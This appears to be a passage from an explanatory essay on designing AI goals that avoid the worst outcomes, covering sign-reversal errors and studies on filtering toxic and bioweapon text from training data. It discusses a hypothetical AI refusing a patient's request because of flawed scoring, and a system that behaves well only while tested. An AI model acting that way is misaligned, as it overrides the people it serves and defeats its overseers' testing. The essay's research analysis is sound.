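A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry objected that an AI designed this way would be indifferent between death and something worse when those were the only options. In the commenter's example, a severely ill person begs to die, and the AI refuses because there is always some chance that the person will enjoy life again.

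The fictional patient's utilities show how large this mistake can be. Suppose the patient is in untreated agony, with a 1% chance of full recovery and a 99% chance of months more agony followed by death. Continuing is worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−20) = −19.7, so the patient would much rather have a painless death, worth 0. An AI that scored both death and agony at 0 would value continuing at 0.1 and refuse the patient's request for a painless death, and it would still refuse if the chance of recovery were one in a million.

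Changing the label's score doesn't help. If death and agony both scored −20, the AI would value continuing at −19.7 and death at −20, so it would still refuse. It would also be too cautious about death in other cases. It would give up an ordinary day for a likely full recovery only if the chance of death was below one in fifteen, while the patient would do so at any chance below one in five. As the earlier gamble showed, an AI that scores agony the same as death also accepts treatments the patient should refuse.

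There are two good replies. Yudkowsky wants the AI to notice outcomes with the bad label and describe them to its operators, so a person could decide whenever every option has that label. An AI can also follow a patient's request without having its own view of whether death is worse than agony, just as a pharmacist can fill a prescription without diagnosing the illness. Both replies work only when a person is available and has time to answer, so they are much more convincing for an early AI with a limited task than for one that makes thousands of medical decisions an hour.

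As the commenter points out, how much the problem matters also depends on how often the AI faces such choices. An AI making a vaccine may never face one. An AI in a hospital would face them every week, so it would be better to teach it the difference and protect it against reversal in other ways.

### Would developers notice a reversed sign?

These designs would be less necessary if developers could reliably catch sign errors before releasing a system. A system that does the opposite of everything its developers want should fail its first test. Many other sign errors would do much less harm. For instance, developers often give a learning system a bonus for trying new things, and reversing that bonus would probably just leave the system repeating what it has already tried.

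But nobody noticed the 2019 sign error until training had finished, and a powerful system might do damage before anyone looked at it. An error can also appear after release. A programmer might reverse the meaning of a database setting without updating every program that uses it, and a system that was still learning would then start lowering the measure it was supposed to raise. A capable enough system might also recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended.

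Developers would probably notice a complete reversal during testing, but a partial one would be harder to catch. A system with the wrong sign only on extreme suffering would behave normally in nearly every test, because hardly any tests involve extreme suffering.

### Removing toxic text

Even if an AI's goals leave out the worst outcomes, its language model was probably trained on a great deal of text about them. Developers could try to remove that text before training. The closest experiments concern toxic text, meaning insulting, obscene or threatening text.

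For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text, using an automatic classifier to choose which documents to remove. They fine-tuned the models to recognise toxicity and answer questions before testing them on those tasks. The table shows how the results changed relative to a model trained on all the text.

| Text removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
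|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 39% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Most toxic 24% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Least toxic 8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering made the models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. The loss was greatest on the hardest cases. With the strongest filter, the score on one set of hateful messages fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, but on a set designed to fool classifiers it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Training on less text may explain some of the loss, though removing the least toxic text made the models better at recognising toxicity.

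Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided that problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant and adding posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. Their models had 1 billion parameters. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. These are the toxicity scores, out of 100, on one of their two tests:

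| Method used after training | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic text started out more toxic but was easier to correct. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did much less damage to its general command of language. Strong steering damaged its command of language more than the clean model's. The benefit from steering peaked at about 10% toxic text. Li and colleagues think that seeing more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress.

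Developers can rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add explanations and context to such text. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was terrible. Rewriting, filtering, examples of refusals and tags on harmful passages together cut the success rate of attacks on a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the result doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed. Rewriting of this kind is a safety method that gives a model more information about what people dread instead of leaving it out.

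Filtering can also remove material unintentionally. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies in which detoxifying the training data marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. Filters may therefore have the same flaw as the reward models that gave low scores to the names of minorities.

### Removing dangerous facts

Filtering works much better against technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. On questions that didn't list answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

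The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after ordinary training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker, but collecting suitable text might be difficult. An earlier team spent more than $200,000 producing the text and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used.

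However, the filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous topics when given a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of such topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

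The filtered models still recognised medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones. When Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse medical questions, the best filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many ordinary questions. But the filtered models struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to distinguish topics within it.

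This is close to what Yudkowsky wants from a single label. A model that knew about suffering only in the way the filtered models knew about medicine could recognise and avoid terrible outcomes without being able to determine which was worst.

### Facts about harm and knowledge of dread

Filtering the training data probably could not produce a model that knows what people want but not what they fear most. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge. Few documents explain precisely how to make a pathogen more infectious, but the fact that people dread agony appears in novels, news reports, medical advice, prayers and letters of condolence. Removing that fact would mean removing much of what people have written about their lives.

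A model might also infer what was left out of its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, though the fine-tuning data never named it. Similarly, a model that had never read a description of agony might infer a good deal about it from text about anaesthetics, hospices and laws against torture. But the model in the experiment already knew about Paris before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that a model could reconstruct something it had never encountered.

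None of these filtering experiments removed descriptions of suffering and then tested whether the model could rank terrible outcomes. Rathi and Radford's method could be used for this, but suffering would be harder to filter than medicine because people describe it mostly in ordinary words. A filter could remove "catheter" from a model's vocabulary with little effect on what else the model learns, but not "pain", "alone" or "trapped".

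Developers also have reasons not to filter heavily. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models, trained with enough computing power, did best with no filter. It tested low-quality text, not harmful text, so it doesn't contradict the results on biological weapons. But it suggests that removing a large share of ordinary writing would make large models worse. Current filters are much narrower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information, as well as plans for more specific filters for individual harms.

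Yudkowsky's principle concerns what the AI's goals identify, so the rest of the system can still know what people fear most. A vaccine-making AI might have goals that mention only the vaccine and the approved side effects, but contain a language model that could describe months of agony in detail. Reversing those goals would not make the AI look for agony, because they don't refer to what the language model has learned about suffering. That protects people from an accidental reversal, but not from someone who deliberately gives the AI a new goal, because that person could ask the language model what people would hate most.
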